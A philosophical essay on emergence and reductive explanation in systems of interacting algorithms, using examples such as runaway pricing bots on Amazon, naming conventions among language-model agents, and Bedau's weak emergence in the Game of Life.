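# Emergence and the limits of reductive explanation in systems of interacting algorithms

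## What it means to call a system of algorithms emergent

A system is emergent when it has features that depend on its parts but differ from any the parts have on their own. Common examples are flocks of birds, traffic jams and chemical compounds. George Henry Lewes gave the word its philosophical use in 1875. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* recounts that he distinguished "resultant" effects, which we can calculate by adding or subtracting the separate causes, from "emergent" effects, which we cannot calculate that way. The weight of a body is resultant because it is the sum of the weights of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes emergence as a combination of dependence and autonomy. For example, a tornado exists only because of the air and dust in it, but a person can understand tornadoes rather well without knowing any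 particle physics.

Interacting algorithms raise the question of emergence in an unusually clear form. Two shops may let programs set their prices, thousands of trading programs may share one exchange, and a company may put several AI agents to work on one body of code. In each case somebody wrote or trained every component and can, in principle, print out all of its code or weights. The system can still do things that nobody built any component to do. This behaviour shows up in macro-variables, which are quantities defined on the whole system, such as a market price or the share of agents that use some convention. A nineteenth-century chemist could attribute a puzzle to not knowing what atoms are, but the parts of a software system can be inspected, so whatever remains puzzling about the whole must have some other source.

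### Three things a "complete description" can mean

When people say that a system does more than "a complete description of its components" explains, they rarely specify which description they mean. They might mean the isolated description, which covers everything true of each component when tested alone. They might mean the full micro-description, which covers all the components, their connections, their inputs and the order in which they run. Or they might mean a complete log of what happened.

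Suppose that two shops sell the same book and set its price with programs. Program A posts 1.25 times its rival's price, because its owner has a good reputation and hopes to earn a premium. Program B posts 0.9 times its rival's price, to undercut. When a tester holds the rival's price at 10, A stays at 12.50 and B stays at 9. Tests at other prices show the same multipliers, so the tester soon knows both rules perfectly. The programs are then connected, so that each responds to the other's price. B starts at 10, A posts 12.50, B posts 11.25, A posts 14.06, and every full round multiplies both prices by 1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125. After twenty rounds, B charges about 105.

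Neither program's description, taken alone, includes a rising price. The same two descriptions also fit a market in which prices stand still. If both programs take the publisher's fixed list price of 10 as the "rival" price, A stays at 12.50 and B at 9. The isolated descriptions therefore leave out the connections and the starting price. They also leave out the running order, which affects how fast prices rise. If both programs start at 10 and update at the same moment, each from the other's last price, the growth takes twice as long and B charges only about 32 after twenty rounds.

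Anyone with the full micro-description can calculate how the price will change. If A multiplies by *a*, B multiplies by *b*, and B starts at *p*, then B's price after *n* rounds of taking turns is *p*(*ab*)ⁿ. Prices rise when *ab* is above 1, stay the same when it equals 1, and fall toward zero when it is below 1. Given A's multiplier of 1.25, the threshold for B's multiplier is 0.8.

The log contains every price that either program ever posted, so there is nothing left to deduce about what happened. What it lacks is any information about what would have happened otherwise. Exactly the same log would result from two programs that ignore each other and read out prepared lists of prices. Someone who has only the log cannot be sure that setting B's multiplier to 0.75 would have stopped the climb. (It would have.)

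In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2002) draws a similar distinction for nature at large. High-level facts are much easier to deduce from all the low-level facts throughout space and time than from low-level laws and initial conditions. Even if nobody could derive the laws of chemistry from the laws that govern atoms, he argues, someone who knew where every atom was at every moment could plausibly work out where the molecules were. For programs, the full micro-description corresponds to the laws and initial conditions, and the log corresponds to the low-level facts. The claim that "the whole cannot be deduced from the parts" is therefore false of the log, but it is usually true of the isolated descriptions because they omit how the parts are connected. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the full micro-description.

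### Supervenience, levels and reduction

A macro-variable supervenes on the full micro-description if it cannot change unless the micro-description changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stricter version, which Jaegwon Kim formulated in 1984. A family of properties A strongly supervenes on a family B if, necessarily, anything with a property F in A also has some property G in B such that, necessarily, anything with G has F. An online notebook entry also titled *Emergent Properties* argues that this means the high-level property is a function of the low-level one. Each micro-state corresponds to exactly one macro-state, but many micro-states may share the same macro-state. For example, an average price of 12 fits posted prices of 10 and 14 as well as 11 and 13.

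Supervenience is a weak condition. The average price in the two-shop market meets it trivially, and most writers on emergence, whatever their views, assume some form of it. It leaves open whether anyone could work out the macro-variable from the lower-level description, and why the two are connected. Whether it holds depends on which description is taken as the base. The climbing market and the motionless one have the same isolated descriptions but different prices, so the price does not supervene on the isolated descriptions.

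"Level" is a relative term. In the two-shop market, the programs are the lower level and the macro-variables are the upper one, but an engineer debugging program A treats A as the whole and its instructions as the parts. The philosopher Paul Humphreys makes the same point about what counts as an atom. Yates (2018) explains in *Emergence*, a review of Humphreys's book of the same name, that a human being is an atom of everyday psychology with respect to belief, because no part of a person has beliefs. By that test, a pricing program is an atom with respect to posting prices.

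Reduction can concern things, laws or explanations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Tim Crane's distinction between ontological reduction, which identifies the entities of one domain with those of a more fundamental one, and explanatory reduction, in which the lower-level theory shows why the higher-level theory is true. Reducing a law means deriving a regularity about the whole from the rules of the parts. The two-shop market reduces in all three ways. It contains only the two programs, their connections and their inputs; its growth of 12.5 per cent a round follows from the multipliers; and that derivation also explains the growth. A large exchange may not reduce in all three ways. Nobody thinks that an exchange with a million trading programs contains some extra participant, so the reduction of things is not in dispute. But analysts may know its regularities only from statistics,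 and a list of every order might not help a reader understand why the market crashed.

### Mill, Broad and Anderson

John Stuart Mill, in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), asked when the joint effect of several causes equals the sum of their separate effects. Two forces that push a body north and east leave it exactly where it would have arrived had they acted one after the other. In chemistry, by contrast, water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and most of the regularities that substances follow separately "cease altogether" when they combine. Mill called the laws that replace them "heteropathic". He thought such cases were exceptional, and he did not regard them all as permanent barriers to deduction. He expected that chemists might some day find the principles that connect a compound's properties with those of its elements,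 but he denied that anyone would ever deduce the laws of life from the laws of the ingredients alone.

Philosophers still start from the definition of emergence that C. D. Broad gave in *The mind and its place in nature* (1925). He considers a whole made of A, B and C in a relation R. Its characteristic properties are emergent if nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C "in isolation or in other wholes" that lack the form R(A, B, C).

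The clause about other wholes is the most important part of Broad's definition. Broad argued that predicting any whole requires two independent pieces of information: how the parts behave separately, and the law by which their separate behaviours combine. His simplest case is a pair of taps, each of which delivers a known amount of water per minute when running alone. Together they may not deliver the sum. If they share a pipe, less flows from each. If one runs hot and the other cold, each runs just as before, but the water changes volume as it mixes. Anyone who confidently predicts the sum is relying on experience with other taps. Knowledge of the separate parts is therefore never enough to predict the whole, so this insufficiency alone does not make a whole emergent. In Broad's sense, a whole is emergent only if experience with other wholes also fails to yield a law of combination that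 covers it.

Broad's example of a whole that can be explained by its parts is a clock. Someone who has never seen one can predict its behaviour from its construction and from what he knows of springs and rigid bodies elsewhere. As far as anyone knew in 1925, chemists could learn the properties of silver chloride only from samples of it. Broad held that if chemistry is emergent, even a "mathematical archangel", who can perform any calculation and see atoms as easily as people see haystacks, must look at a sample. The compound's properties still depend on its elements, since silver and chlorine in the right proportions and relations always give something with those properties, and nothing else does. Broad's emergence is therefore a kind of supervenience in which the properties of the whole cannot be deduced from what is known of the parts elsewhere.

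Emergentism lost its leading example, Broad's case from chemistry, when quantum mechanics began to explain chemical bonding in the late 1920s. Broad had allowed for this possibility, but the episode shows that our failure to deduce something so far is a poor reason to think it can't be deduced.

By Broad's definition, the two-shop market is no more emergent than a clock. Its law of combination is that one program's output becomes the other's input, and that law is the same whatever the programs are. A programmer who has learned it from other systems can predict the climb without watching this pair. The same seems true of any set of programs on a computer, so it is hard to see how software could be emergent in his sense.

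In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied the "constructionist" corollary that we can "start from those laws and reconstruct the universe". He ranked the sciences so that the elementary entities of each obey the laws of the one below, but argued that each step up still needs new concepts. Size alone can make new concepts necessary. The ammonia molecule turns itself inside out about thirty billion times a second. Phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier, should in theory do so too, but nobody observes it at a measurable rate, and sugar molecules never do it. All three obey the same laws, but to describe sugar a physicist must drop the symmetry that governs ammonia. Physicists also had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity thirty years before anyone explained it.

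Anderson wavers on how strong the barrier is. In one place he expects synthesis to be "all but impossible". In another he says that a computer starting from the laws would have to do "two impossible things", one of which is to solve a problem with infinitely many bodies. *Fifty years of 'More is different'* (2022), a retrospective by eight scientists, summarises him as saying that we "cannot infer" chemistry from physics, which leaves open whether the inference is impossible in principle or only in practice.

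### Weak and strong, at a time and over time

Strong emergence, the modern version of Broad's notion, refers to macro facts that nobody could deduce, even in principle, from the full micro-description. The meaning of "weak emergence" is less settled. Chalmers uses it for high-level facts that are unexpected given the low-level principles. Mark Bedau, whose account is the most widely used for computer models, uses it for behaviour that can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. Jessica Wilson's *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024) defines an emergent entity as one that depends materially on its parts at each moment but is distinct from them and has causal efficacy of its own, whether or not it is surprising or hard to compute. According to a review of her *Metaphysical Emergence* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she counts such emergence as weak if it is consistent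 with physicalism, the view that physical phenomena constitute and fix everything else, and as strong if it is not. The reviewer doubts that these are the only two options.

These definitions can classify the same case differently. The price climb might well astonish both shopkeepers, which would make it weakly emergent in Chalmers's sense. It does not meet Bedau's condition, because the formula *p*(*ab*)ⁿ gives the price at round one million without running the earlier rounds. Bedau's definition is the easiest to check against a program, so it is the useful default for systems of algorithms.

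Philosophers also distinguish emergence at one time ("synchronic") from emergence over time ("diachronic"). The average price at noon depends on the two prices posted at noon, which is a relation between levels at a single moment, while the climb from 10 to 105 is a process. Mill's cases are mostly processes, in which causes combine and an effect follows. Broad's silver chloride has its properties for as long as the arrangement lasts. People who study interacting programs usually have a process in mind, such as the spread of a convention. They can easily move from "this arose over time" to "this is something over and above the programs", but the second claim is about a single time and needs its own argument.

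Humphreys combined this distinction with another in *Computational and Conceptual Emergence* (2008), where he sorted accounts of emergence into inferential, conceptual and ontological ones. His later essay *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks* explains the difference in terms of what emerges from what. In inferential emergence, consequences emerge from a representation by reasoning. In conceptual emergence, concepts emerge from other concepts when people must represent a phenomenon in a new way to understand it. In ontological emergence, one thing in the world emerges from another. Humphreys finds ontological emergence reasonably clear for processes but obscure at a single moment, since it is hard to say how one of two things that exist together has emerged from the other. He concludes that emergence at a single moment is only ever inferential or conceptual, though he sets consciousness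 aside and admits in a reply to readers that he is going a little beyond his arguments. He also doesn't expect a single theory of emergence soon, because philosophers disagree too much about the core cases for counterexamples to refute anyone's account.

Yates questions what Humphreys's ontological kind of emergence adds to the inferential kind. Humphreys looks for the same marks in both, including novelty, autonomy and holism, and it is unclear what novelty an ontologically emergent thing has that an underivable pattern lacks. The objection seems fair, and it applies to software. An argument that nobody can predict what a market of programs will do establishes inferential emergence at most. Showing that the market is a new thing with powers of its own requires further premises.

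### Language-model agents, and a different use of "emergent"

A pricing program can be described in isolation in one line, but a language-model agent needs a longer description. A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. An agent is such a model inside a loop of ordinary code. The code gives the model a text containing instructions, a record of events so far and the latest results, and the model produces more text. The code then carries out any action in that text (run a command, edit a file, send a message, place an order), adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The component thus includes the weights, the instructions, the stored record and the tools, and two agents with identical weights but different records can respond differently to the same message.

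Agents interact when the output of one ends up in the input of another. Most simply, one agent sends another a message. Agents can also interact through shared files, as when one edits a document and another's code loads the changed version hours later. In a market, the only link may be a price, as it is for A and B.

No tester can try an agent on every possible record. Broad made a similar point about chemicals, whose "latent" properties may appear only in the presence of a particular other substance. The parallel is imperfect, because anyone who has the agent's weights can compute its response to a given text, so the response is derivable even if no one has tested it. Chance complicates this a little, because models commonly pick each next word at random from a list of weighted candidates, and the full micro-description has to include those draws among the inputs. Kim (2024), in *What Is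 Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, notes that a network's computations give the same output for the same inputs under the same conditions, but that randomisation may make those conditions infeasible to reproduce in practice.

Kim works one level down, treating a single network as the whole and its numbers and artificial neurons as the parts. She classes the network's capacity to predict as weakly emergent and fully reducible. A single neuron lacks that capacity, much as a brick can't provide the shelter that a building does.

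AI researchers also use "emergent abilities" to mean skills that are absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Some critics, whom Kim mentions in passing, think this abruptness depends on the benchmark. Suppose a test gives credit only for ten correct digits in a row, and errors on different digits are independent. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 0.1 per cent, one at 80 per cent per digit scores 11 per cent, and one at 95 per cent scores 60 per cent. The score appears to leap even though the skill improves steadily. Either way, the dispute is about models that researchers test one at a time, so it concerns how the isolated description changes as engineers enlarge a single component. By contrast, the prices of A and B climb while both programs stay the same, at one line of arithmetic each.

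## Properties that cannot be summed from the parts

The two-shop market is not emergent in Broad's sense, but the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt uses a weaker definition. He calls a property of a whole emergent if it depends on how the parts fit together, whether or not anyone can derive it. His example in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006) is an electronic oscillator, which an engineer makes by connecting an inductor, a capacitor and a resistor to a voltage source in the right way. None of these parts oscillates alone, but an engineer can use electrical theory to calculate the circuit's frequency from their properties. Wimsatt thinks this is intuitively a case of emergence, and it is also a perfectly good reduction.

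Parts can fit together in too many ways to list, so Wimsatt instead asks what would make a property independent of how a system's parts are organised. He calls such properties aggregative and treats properties that are not aggregative as emergent.

### Four conditions

Wimsatt starts from a composition function, an equation that gives a property of the system in terms of the properties of its parts. For mass, the function is simple addition. The property is aggregative if it meets four conditions:

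1. Swapping: it stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or exchanges them for others of the relevant kind.
2. Scaling: it changes at most in amount, not in character, when someone adds or removes parts.
3. Regrouping: it stays the same when someone takes the system apart and reassembles it.
4. Independence: the parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing it.

Mass meets all four of Wimsatt's conditions. Volume fails the independence condition because salt and water take up less room once the salt dissolves than they did apart. Haemoglobin's capacity to carry oxygen also fails it, because the four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than four separate ones would. Wimsatt admits that the conditions may overlap and that the composition function need not be addition.

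Wimsatt's most useful example is a chain of idealised amplifiers, each of which multiplies the signal from the one before. The total amplification is the product of the separate ratios, so it is the same in any order or grouping, and an extra amplifier multiplies it again. Wimsatt accepts multiplication here, although it might seem to violate independence, because the exponent is the relevant quantity. The loudness that people hear rises by an equal step each time the signal is multiplied by the same factor.

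All of this depends on the amplifiers forming a single chain. Suppose instead that a ×2 and a ×3 amplifier work side by side and the sum of their outputs goes through a ×4 amplifier. The total is (2 + 3) × 4 = 20. If the ×2 and the ×4 swap places, it is (4 + 3) × 2 = 14. Real amplifiers also stop multiplying by a constant factor when a signal is very weak or very strong, so their order matters even in a single chain.

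### A $23.7 million book about flies

The market of programs A and B simplifies a real one. In 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a classic, out-of-print work of developmental biology. Eisen recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that used copies started at $35.54, but two shops offered new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The other cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

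Eisen kept checking the page and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a shop called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Eisen guessed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. He suspected that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy one elsewhere if someone ordered it, so it had to charge well above the going price. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97.

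Each round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. Ten rounds raise $2,198,177.95 to $23.70 million, which matches the peak. Eisen did not see the start, but a climb from $134.97 to that peak would have taken about 51 rounds, or seven weeks at one round a day.

As with A and B, testing either program against a fixed price would have shown nothing alarming. With the rival's price held at $100, profnath's stays at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06. Two copies of profnath's rule would lower prices by about 0.34 per cent a round, halving them in about 204 rounds. Two copies of bordeebook's rule would raise prices by 61 per cent a round.

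### Testing the growth rate

If we treat the growth factor per round, 1.268, as the property of the whole, the two programs resemble two amplifiers in a ring, each amplifying the other's output.

If the two shops traded rules, the factor would still be 1.268, so the growth rate passes the condition when the two rules are swapped. But the condition also covers exchange for other parts of the relevant kind, and someone has to decide what that kind is. If it is "programs that hold steady against a fixed price", then a second copy of profnath's rule can replace bordeebook's, and prices fall instead of climbing. The growth rate also depends on each shop's position. If a third shop posts 0.75 times bordeebook's price and no program reads the third shop's price, the other two shops' prices still climb by 27 per cent a round. If bordeebook and the third shop then change places, so that profnath and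 the third shop read each other, the factor becomes 0.9983 × 0.75, or 0.749, and prices fall by a quarter every round.

Scaling gives a mixed result. If the third shop joins the ring, so that each of the three programs reads the next one's price, the new factor is the old one times 0.75, which is 0.951. Only the amount has changed, as the condition requires, though one could argue that a switch from rising to falling prices is a change in character. Removing one of the original two shops is a clearer failure, because the remaining program has no rival's price to multiply and growth stops altogether instead of dropping by half.

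Regrouping can be tested with four programs, two using each rule. In mixed pairs, every price climbs by 27 per cent a round. If programs with the same rule are paired, prices fall by 0.34 per cent a round in one pair and climb by 61 per cent in the other. If all four take turns in one ring, every price climbs by 61 per cent a round, including those of the shops that undercut. Within a single ring, though, grouping neighbours does not change the result. An analyst can, for example, treat a neighbouring profnath and bordeebook as one unit that multiplies the price by 1.268.

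Independence depends on the units. In dollars the growth fails badly. Against a fixed price, neither program produces any growth, but together they added about $590,000 to bordeebook's price in the first round after the laboratory found the book and about $5 million in the last. In base-10 logarithms, bordeebook contributes +0.1040 a round and profnath −0.0007. The sum is 0.1033, so the price gains an extra zero about every ten rounds. Wimsatt's allowance for amplifiers covers this case too, since a fixed sum of logarithms is the same thing as a fixed percentage growth. What the logarithms cannot supply is the ring. If both programs read a fixed list price, the two contributions still add up to 0.1033, but nothing grows. (Nor does either multiplier alone tell an analyst whether prices will rise; information that comes only from several components jointly is what information theorists call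 synergy.)

Eisen remarks that neither shop had built in a sanity check on its prices. A ceiling would have made the programs behave like real amplifiers, which stop multiplying when the signal gets too strong. If bordeebook's program had refused to go above $1,000, its price would have settled at $1,000 and profnath's at $998.30. If profnath's program had had the ceiling instead, its price would have settled at $1,000 and bordeebook's at $1,270.59. The final prices would therefore depend on which program had the ceiling, and the product of the multipliers would no longer describe them.

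The growth rate is therefore aggregative if the analyst uses logarithms, treats whole programs as the parts, keeps them in one ring and leaves out ceilings. Wimsatt thinks most apparent aggregativity depends on conditions like these. People hold some feature of the organisation constant because it usually is constant, and then forget that they did so.

### Naming conventions among language-model agents

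Wimsatt borrows a distinction between composed and evolved systems from the biologist Richard Levins. An engineer can specify the parts of a composed system completely by studying each one alone. The parts of an evolved system have developed together and may be hard even to tell apart. The book market is composed, and programs that learn from each other's prices come closer to the evolved kind. Language-model agents with fixed weights and a changing record fall in between.

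*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes experiments in which populations of LLM agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly selected agents each choose a "name" from the same list of ten letters. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; if not, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt includes its last five games, with both players' choices and its own score. The prompt does not mention a wider population, and the software shuffles the list every time so that no letter benefits from coming first. The standard population had 24 agents, all running the same model. The team tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

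Although nobody had told the agents to agree as a group, populations of all four models settled on a single letter, usually by about the fifteenth round. Populations of up to 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed, as did populations that chose from all 26 letters.

Some letters won far more often than others, though no letter is better than any other. The obvious explanation is a preference in the model itself, so the team recorded what agents chose in their first game, when they had no history. Given the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly chose A, and so did the populations. On the ten-letter list, which left out A, Llama 3 and 3.1 agents also had detectable preferences. Llama 2 and Claude agents had no statistically detectable preferences, yet their populations still favoured particular letters.

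The team then cut the list to two letters, Q and M, and sampled at least 5,000 first choices from each of the four models. No model showed a significant preference, but the populations still leaned towards one letter. The Llama 3.1 results show how this happens. An agent almost always repeats its letter after matching its partner and almost always switches after failing. The choice between Q and M stays close to even over the first two games, but in the third a difference appears among agents that have failed twice. An agent that played M against Q, and then Q against M, goes back to M 85 per cent of the time, while an agent with the mirror-image history goes back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Across the eight most likely histories, the average chance of choosing M is 56 per cent. From then on, agents are more likely to meet M in successful games, which makes them more likely to play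 it again.

Ashery and colleagues conclude that a collective bias can arise among agents that have no individual bias, which is right if "individual bias" means a preference in the first game. But a description of one agent in isolation also includes how it responds to any history a tester writes into its prompt, and the 85 and 45 per cent figures describe such responses. A tester could obtain all eight numbers from a single agent, average them and predict the lean towards M before any two agents had met. The collective bias still isn't aggregative, because it depends on the sequence of meetings and on what each agent remembers of them. Twenty-four agents split into 12 isolated pairs would have no way to agree on a common letter.

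The last experiments started with a population that had long agreed on one letter and introduced agents that always play the other. With too few of these committed agents, the population ends up in a mixed state. Above a critical share, everyone switches. The critical share was larger when the population had settled on the stronger letter (the one it would have been more likely to choose from scratch). It also varied between models, from as low as 2 per cent for Llama 3, which is a single agent in a population of 48, to as high as 67 per cent for Llama 2. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter with no committed agents at all. Ashery and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with people that supported a threshold of 25 per cent.

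These thresholds show a clear failure of scaling, since adding one committed agent may change little or may convert everybody. The exact percentages are less reliable because, for most of the models, the team counted a switch only if it happened within 30 rounds. The thresholds might be lower in longer runs. Agents also met at random, whereas real agents usually deal with some partners much more than others.

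### Correct agents and a worsening codebase

A system can fail even when every component works correctly, because correctness is not aggregative, though engineers often treat it as if it were. Suppose one agent changes a function to return prices in cents instead of dollars, and updates all the code that uses it. Another agent, working on its own copy, adds a new invoice page that expects dollars. Both changes pass all their tests, but when an engineer merges them, the invoices are wrong by a factor of a hundred. The engineer can add up the lines each agent changed to get the total, but whether the merged code is correct also depends on how the changes interact.

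Human programmers can also misunderstand how their code should fit together, and they usually guard against this with a formal contract that states exactly what each piece of code accepts and returns. In *More Is Different: Toward a Theory of Emergence in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026), the software researcher Daniel Russo argues that AI agents often lack this protection. They coordinate through shared files and instructions in ordinary language, and two agents can read the same instruction differently without either breaking a rule. Russo thinks a shared codebase can therefore deteriorate even when each agent does its own task correctly. In his example, one change could fail an automated test, a second agent could respond by undoing related work, and that could conflict with what a third agent was doing. Within hours, the first change might lead to a dozen others.

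The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because Russo relies entirely on other people's experiments. He cites Cemri and colleagues for failure rates between 41 and 86.7 per cent in autonomous coding pipelines, and he interprets their classification of the failures as showing that most come from locally sensible decisions. He also reports that agents that solve 65 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of isolated repairs, solve only 21 per cent on SWE-EVO, where the tasks depend on one another. Russo attributes the whole drop to interaction, but it could equally mean that the SWE-EVO tasks are harder.

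Russo's other figures bear less directly on the claim. GitClear's analysis of 211 million changed lines links worse code to heavier AI use, and the 2024 DORA report found that software delivery became 7.2 per cent less stable while adoption of AI tools rose by 25 per cent. Both findings are correlations. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced developers worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI tools, but its study did not test agents interacting with each other. Perhaps the most relevant example is Agentless, a system that deliberately limits autonomy. Russo reports that it outperforms fully autonomous multi-agent pipelines on the same benchmark, but it differs from them in more than the amount of interaction. A direct test would give the same agents the same tasks, once on separate copies of the code and once on a shared copy, and compare the results.

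Russo acknowledges that much remains untested, and he offers seven propositions and says what would refute each. One is that code becomes disordered faster in projects where agents make over 30 per cent of the changes than in projects where they make under 10 per cent. He would test this on at least 20 comparable codebases. Another is that reliability changes abruptly somewhere between one and three agents per human engineer. He derives that range from studies of how much code people can review, so it reflects a human limit.

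### The objection that almost everything is emergent

If emergence is the failure of aggregativity, many properties are emergent. A pile of rocks is stable in some arrangements and not in others, so its stability is emergent, and so is the volume of salt water. The only properties that Wimsatt confidently counts as aggregative under every decomposition are conserved quantities in physics, such as mass-energy, momentum and net charge. A critic can fairly ask what we learn about a market of pricing programs by calling it emergent when the term covers so much.

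Wimsatt accepts that true aggregativity is very rare, but argues that the label "emergent" matters less than which condition fails, for which way of dividing up the system, and how badly. Some systems nearly meet the conditions, such as those whose groups of parts interact only weakly with other groups, which Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable. In the book market, regrouping within a ring is harmless, but changing who reads whose price can make prices collapse instead of climb, so an engineer who wants to prevent runaway prices should look at the connections as well as the rules. In the naming game, population size made little difference up to 200 agents, but a single stubborn agent could sometimes change the whole outcome.

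This undemanding notion of emergence is compatible with reduction. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, observes that most philosophical accounts of emergence are incompatible with reduction, whereas most scientists who use the word mean only that a property depends on how the parts are organised. He objects to the claim that a whole is "nothing but" its parts, which he considers justified only when all four conditions hold. Explaining a whole by its parts together with their organisation is still reduction, and he thinks it usually works.

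This seems a good answer to the charge of triviality. But Wimsatt's conditions do not distinguish the book market, where a short formula gives every future price, from a system that an analyst can only work through step by step.

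## Weak emergence: behaviour that can be derived only by running the system

Mark Bedau's definition of weak emergence separates these two cases. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) starts with a system of small parts, each with a state called its microstate. A macrostate is a property of the whole that consists entirely of microstates, often averaged together, as in an average price. A rule called the microdynamic determines how the microstates change over time. Anything else that affects them is an external condition. A closed, deterministic system has only one external condition, its starting state. In an open system, whatever enters or leaves is also an external condition. If the microdynamic involves chance, the result of every chance event is one too.

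A macrostate is weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the microdynamic and the external conditions, "but only by simulation". To simulate a system is to apply its rule repeatedly, feeding in the external conditions as they arise, and see whether the macrostate appears. Strongly emergent facts don't meet this definition because nobody could derive them at all, and the book market doesn't meet it because a formula gives its prices without simulation.

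The definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If someone later discovered a formula for the behaviour of a system that everyone had been simulating, that would show the behaviour had never been weakly emergent. Speed doesn't matter either. Bedau argues that even a calculator vastly faster than any human would still have to go through every step.

Bedau later revised the definition twice. *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* allows for degrees. In the central case, a property can be derived only by simulation, even in principle, and the simulation is finite and feasible. In a weaker case, a shortcut exists in principle but is useless in practice, and in a stronger one, the simulation would be unfeasible or infinite. *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (Bedau 2008) replaces derivation with explanation. The micro properties explain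 the macro property, but the explanation is incompressible because it has to follow the local causes and effects one after another, which Bedau calls "crawling the causal web".

### Two patterns of five cells

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in the 1960s. It is played on an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. That rule is the whole microdynamic, and the starting pattern is the only external condition.

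A glider is a pattern of five living cells. On an otherwise empty grid, the same shape reappears one cell further along the diagonal after four steps. The same shape under the same rule must do the same thing again, so after a million steps the glider will be 250,000 cells along the diagonal. Its position is not weakly emergent, because it can be calculated from the first four steps without running the rest.

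The R-pentomino also has five cells: a column of three, one to the left of the middle cell and one to the right of the top cell. The first step is easy to work out. The middle cell has four living neighbours and dies, the other four cells survive, and two new ones appear, making six. After that the pattern spreads irregularly. At step 100 it includes five stable 2×2 blocks, a glider and several unstable clusters. By step 150 only three blocks are left and there are two gliders.

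In the Game of Life, some patterns produce living cells forever, such as "glider guns", which keep producing new gliders. Bedau writes that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether the R-pentomino also grows forever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, and what remains, apart from the gliders that have flown off, fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau admits that he has no proof that a shortcut is impossible, and he treats the claim that none exists as an empirical one with good support.

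A small change to the rule can remove the weak emergence. In a variant that Bedau calls Spreading Life, a cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive and then never dies, so a single living cell becomes a square of (2*n* + 1)² cells after *n* steps. In another variant, 3-3 Life, a living cell needs exactly three living neighbours to survive, and every starting pattern soon shrinks to a few small remnants. Anyone who has watched some runs can predict that the next one will shrink too, but Bedau still counts the shrinking as weakly emergent because observers learned the regularity from past runs and did not derive it from the rule. By the same reasoning, a trader who has seen a hundred similar markets may forecast the next one correctly even if its behaviour is weakly emergent.

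### A street of discounting shops

Interacting pricing programs can also be hard to predict without running them. In one example, each shop on a long street either charges full price or offers a discount. Every night, each shop's program checks its own price and the prices of the shops on either side. The shop offers a discount the next day if it or the shop on its right is discounting now, unless all three shops are. If only one shop is discounting on the first day, the number of discounting shops over the first ten days is 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 3, 5, 6, 8, 5.

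Programmers know this rule as Rule 110. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, reports Cook's proof that the rule can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable starting row. The leading edge of the discounts is still easy to predict, because it moves left by exactly one shop a day. The number of discounting shops behind that edge has no such obvious formula. So whether there is weak emergence depends on the macro-variable as well as the system.

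For a population of language-model agents, the microdynamic includes the weights, the code around each model, the rules for passing output between agents, and the order in which the agents run. The external conditions are the initial instructions and records, the messages from users, whatever the agents' tools fetch from outside, and the random draws by which the models choose their words. Bedau points out that predicting an open system would require knowing all such inputs in advance, which is possible only "in principle".

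Other firms' programs can be treated as part of the system or as external conditions. A company that runs ten agents in a market usually can't see its rivals' code, so it has to treat their prices as external. A regulator with access to everybody's code could include the rivals in the system. The same price rise might then be weakly emergent in the regulator's system but an input to the company's.

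In the naming game of Ashery and colleagues, someone who knew every pairing and every random draw could run the agents to find out which letter wins, and there may be no other way to get the exact result. The general tendency towards M is not weakly emergent, because a tester can predict it from single agents.

### Replaying a log and running the programs

An engineer can simulate an incident in Bedau's sense by giving the programs the same external conditions as before and letting them compute their responses again. Playing back the log also reproduces the incident but does not derive it.

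The difference matters once the engineer changes something. Suppose bordeebook had recorded profnath's prices during the climb to $23.7 million, and wanted to know what would have happened if its own program had matched profnath's price. If it fed the recorded prices to the altered program, its price would still climb by about 27 per cent a round, because the recorded prices do. If both programs ran together, prices would slowly fall, multiplied by 0.9983 each round. Profnath's prices were a response to bordeebook's, so the recording is valid only as long as bordeebook's program stays the same. The same is true of recorded messages from users, who would have typed something else if the agents had answered differently.

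Bedau's definition allows only the microdynamic and the external conditions as premises. It therefore excludes this apparent counterexample: R-pentominoes eventually stop growing; this pattern is an R-pentomino; therefore it will stop growing. The argument is valid and involves no simulation, but its first premise already contains the result, and people know that premise only because somebody ran the pattern.

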